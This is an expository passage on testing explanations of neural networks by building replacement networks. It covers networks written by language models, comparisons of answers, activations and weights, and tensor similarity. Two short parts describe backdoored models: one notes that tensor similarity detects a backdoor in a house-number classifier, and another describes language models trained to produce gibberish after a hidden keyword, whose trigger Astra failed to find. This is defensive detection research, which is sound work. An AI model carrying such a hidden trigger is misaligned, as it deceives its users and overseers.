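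Language models also help people build very small transformers. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions AdderBoard, a public ranking of the smallest transformers that can add two ten-digit numbers. Some entries made by people working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, have fewer than 100 parameters. *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues) trains one network to produce the weights of another, which should add numbers mod any given prime.

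A network written without looking at the trained one is poor evidence about how the trained one works. Astra designed its Breakout player from the rules of the game, so it would have scored the same whatever mechanism a trained player used. Neither a matching score nor the much better one it achieved would therefore favour one explanation of the trained player over another.

The written weights also look very different from trained ones. Astra made only 815 of the 20,486 weights nonzero. Those weights have a typical size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000, and they make the units behave like on/off switches. Reinforcement learning makes nearly all the weights nonzero, with a typical size of 0.08 and none as large as 9.

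### Reading a network before rebuilding it

A rebuilt network is better evidence for an explanation if its builder works from the original's weights. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to Claude Opus 5.5 and to a separate copy of Astra, and asked each to translate the weights into an ordinary computer program. The models could analyse the weights but had instructions not to run the network or the game.

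Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. The network ignores the bricks. Both programs model its first layer as using two units to track the ball's direction and four to calculate which column the ball will reach, and its second layer as steering the paddle to that column.

The two models also translated three weaker written networks, including one that scored 14 and another that scored 1. Their programs again matched every move. This is especially strong evidence that the translations came from the weights, because a program based only on the rules of Breakout would be unlikely to make exactly the same bad moves.

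These networks were easier to read than trained networks because they were sparse and a language model had designed them as programs. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games and asked Astra what each one did. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified the nine holes but incorrectly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it. The player has to choose the "do nothing" action, which hits the mole. Each weight in the first layer belongs to a particular square of the board, so the layout was visible there, but the effect of the "do nothing" action was not.

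Prior knowledge can also be mistaken for successful reading of a network's weights. Ahmed gave Claude the weights of small image classifiers. Claude recognised that some had been trained on CIFAR-10, but it gave the same answer for classifiers trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed changed the order of the CIFAR-10 labels, Claude still worked out which outputs belonged to vehicles, but it named them according to the usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. Because Claude knows so much about the dataset, an explanation like this could lead to a working classifier and still misdescribe the original network.

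### Comparing answers, activations and parts

Comparing the two networks' answers one by one gives more evidence than comparing their accuracy. Suppose the trained network and the built network each sort images into ten classes and label 90% of them correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 81% of the images. If the built network instead repeats nine out of every ten of the trained network's mistakes, with the same wrong labels, they will agree on 98%.

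Shared mistakes can also come from blurred or mislabelled pictures that would confuse any network. A second network, trained in the same way from different random weights, provides a baseline. If it shares six of the first network's ten mistakes, a built network that also shares six hasn't captured anything specific to the first network, but one that shares nine may have.

Two networks with the same answers may still use different intermediate steps, so the researcher next compares their activations. The comparison has to allow for units in a different order, or for a rotation of the whole layer. But a match is meaningless if the map between the activations is too flexible. With 500 hidden units and only 500 inputs, for example, a linear map can usually turn one network's activations into any values. The researcher can therefore fit the map on some inputs and test it on others.

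A random network is a useful control here too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They measured how well an AI-written description of each feature predicted where it was active. In many cases the scores were similar for the trained and random models. Features that people can describe may therefore come from the structure of the text alone.

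One difference was that features became less closely tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. A researcher who finds that a built network's activations match the trained network's should also check how closely a random network matches them.

Swapping a built part into the trained network tests whether the later layers can use its output. Nanda and colleagues did this when they replaced 433 hidden units with formulas for modular addition. A successful swap shows that the built part's output is sufficient for the later layers on the inputs tested.

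The researcher also has to measure the loss with the part removed. If removing it raises the loss by 2 nats and the built replacement raises it by 0.1, the replacement recovers 95% of the part's contribution. If removing it raises the loss by only 0.1, almost any replacement would seem to work. The part may be unimportant, or another part may do the same job. Replacing several parts together can help tell these cases apart, because the other part can't compensate if the researcher has replaced it too.

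### Unusual inputs and wrong symmetries

Two mechanisms may agree on all ordinary inputs and differ elsewhere. For example, the Breakout networks by Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 follow similar plans, but Goworek and colleagues found a difference that watching them play would never reveal, because it appears only on boards that can't occur in the game. Astra's units always switch fully on or off, so the rules translated from its network matched it even on those boards. The decision units in Claude's network have much smaller weights, and exact rules match that network only on possible boards.

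The unusual inputs should be ones for which the explanation predicts a definite output. If a network adds angles, for example, we can calculate what it should output for an embedding halfway between those for 3 and 4. If the trained network gives a different output, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if it predicts every ordinary answer.

A network built with the wrong symmetry can test whether the matching loss depends on the right one. For the four curve detectors, rotation symmetry reduces 16 weights to four free values. A control network could have the same number of free values without the rotation symmetry if its 16 weights were divided at random into four groups of four, with the weights in each group forced to be equal. If the control reaches the same loss after the same training, the rotation symmetry made no measurable difference to the loss.

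The control needs to be tuned as carefully as the preferred network. If a researcher tries 50 learning rates for the preferred network and one for the control, any difference in loss may come only from the tuning. Training each network from several random starts would also show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Comparing functions through their weights

No list of test inputs covers everything a network might receive. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity, a measure that compares two networks' functions from their weights, without any data. It works for networks whose units multiply two weighted sums instead of applying ReLU. Such a network's output is a polynomial in its inputs, such as 3x₁x₂ + x₁². A tensor (a table that can have more than two dimensions) holds the polynomial's coefficients.

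Tensor similarity first removes differences between the two tables that don't affect the output, such as the order in which a unit multiplies its two sums. It then treats the tables as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 only if one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. The full tables for deep networks are too large for direct calculation to be practical, so the method works through the networks layer by layer.

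Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and another computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and x₃ is zero in all of the test data. Their outputs on that data are identical, but their tensor similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71, because the second network's weights still contain the second product. Because the measure compares weights, it can also detect the backdoor in the house-number classifier without any images of the diamond.

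Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also used the measure on a network that was learning modular addition. By comparing saved copies from different points in training, they found that the network continued to reorganise after it was already answering every unseen pair correctly. The frequencies it used did not settle until near the end of training. Measuring accuracy or comparing only final networks would not have shown this.

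The measure is a limited test of mechanism because it compares only functions. Two deep networks that compute the same polynomial through different steps get a score of 1, and a researcher would have to apply the measure to parts of the networks to compare those steps. The measure also counts differences on inputs that may never occur, so a low score doesn't always matter in practice.

The larger restriction is that tensor similarity doesn't work for standard networks with ReLU or softmax. The researchers think such networks probably have no measure that doesn't depend on data, ignores irrelevant differences in the weights and is practical for large networks. They report that transformers built from multiplying units perform about as well as ordinary ones, but existing language models would have to be retrained. The accuracy proofs for group multiplication also start from the weights and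 do work with ReLU, but so far only for tiny networks.

### Large models without a known symmetry

Most of what a large language model does has no known symmetry. The months form a circle because the year repeats, but no known group of transformations explains how a model recalls the capital of France or judges whether an argument is valid. For such behaviour, the builder has no symmetry from which to derive a function or a rule for tying weights.

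The method can still apply to one part of a large model, such as its treatment of months, but a successful replacement would support an explanation of only that part.

For everything else, the explanation has to come from another source. Language models can turn a known procedure into weights, but they do much worse without one. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without access to any images. The three networks it wrote, which combined detectors for strokes and loops into digits, averaged 49.6% accuracy. Matching each image to the closest average digit image gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size gets 96.7%. Digit recognition is also a small problem compared with what a language model learns to do.

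Reading large networks is no easier. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra reliably read networks of 353 weights without tools but did worse at 3,457. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of language models with 190 million parameters, having trained one model in each pair to produce gibberish after a keyword. Astra identified the altered model in all 10 attempts when the training had included the keyword throughout, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers had added it afterwards. It never found the keyword or described the keyword's effect, so there was no description that anyone could test by building a network.

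Cammarata argues that most units have a single describable meaning. If so, researchers could write replacements from the descriptions without a symmetry, though they would have to test many replacements together.

Training can also make a model easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues force most of a language model's weights to be zero during training, so that each unit has only a few connections. They then remove everything a particular task doesn't need. The small circuits that remain often contain units for recognisable concepts, with easily interpreted connections between them. The method doesn't require a symmetry, and a builder could try to write the remaining weights by hand. The result would explain the sparse model, but someone would still have to show that an ordinary model does the task the same way.
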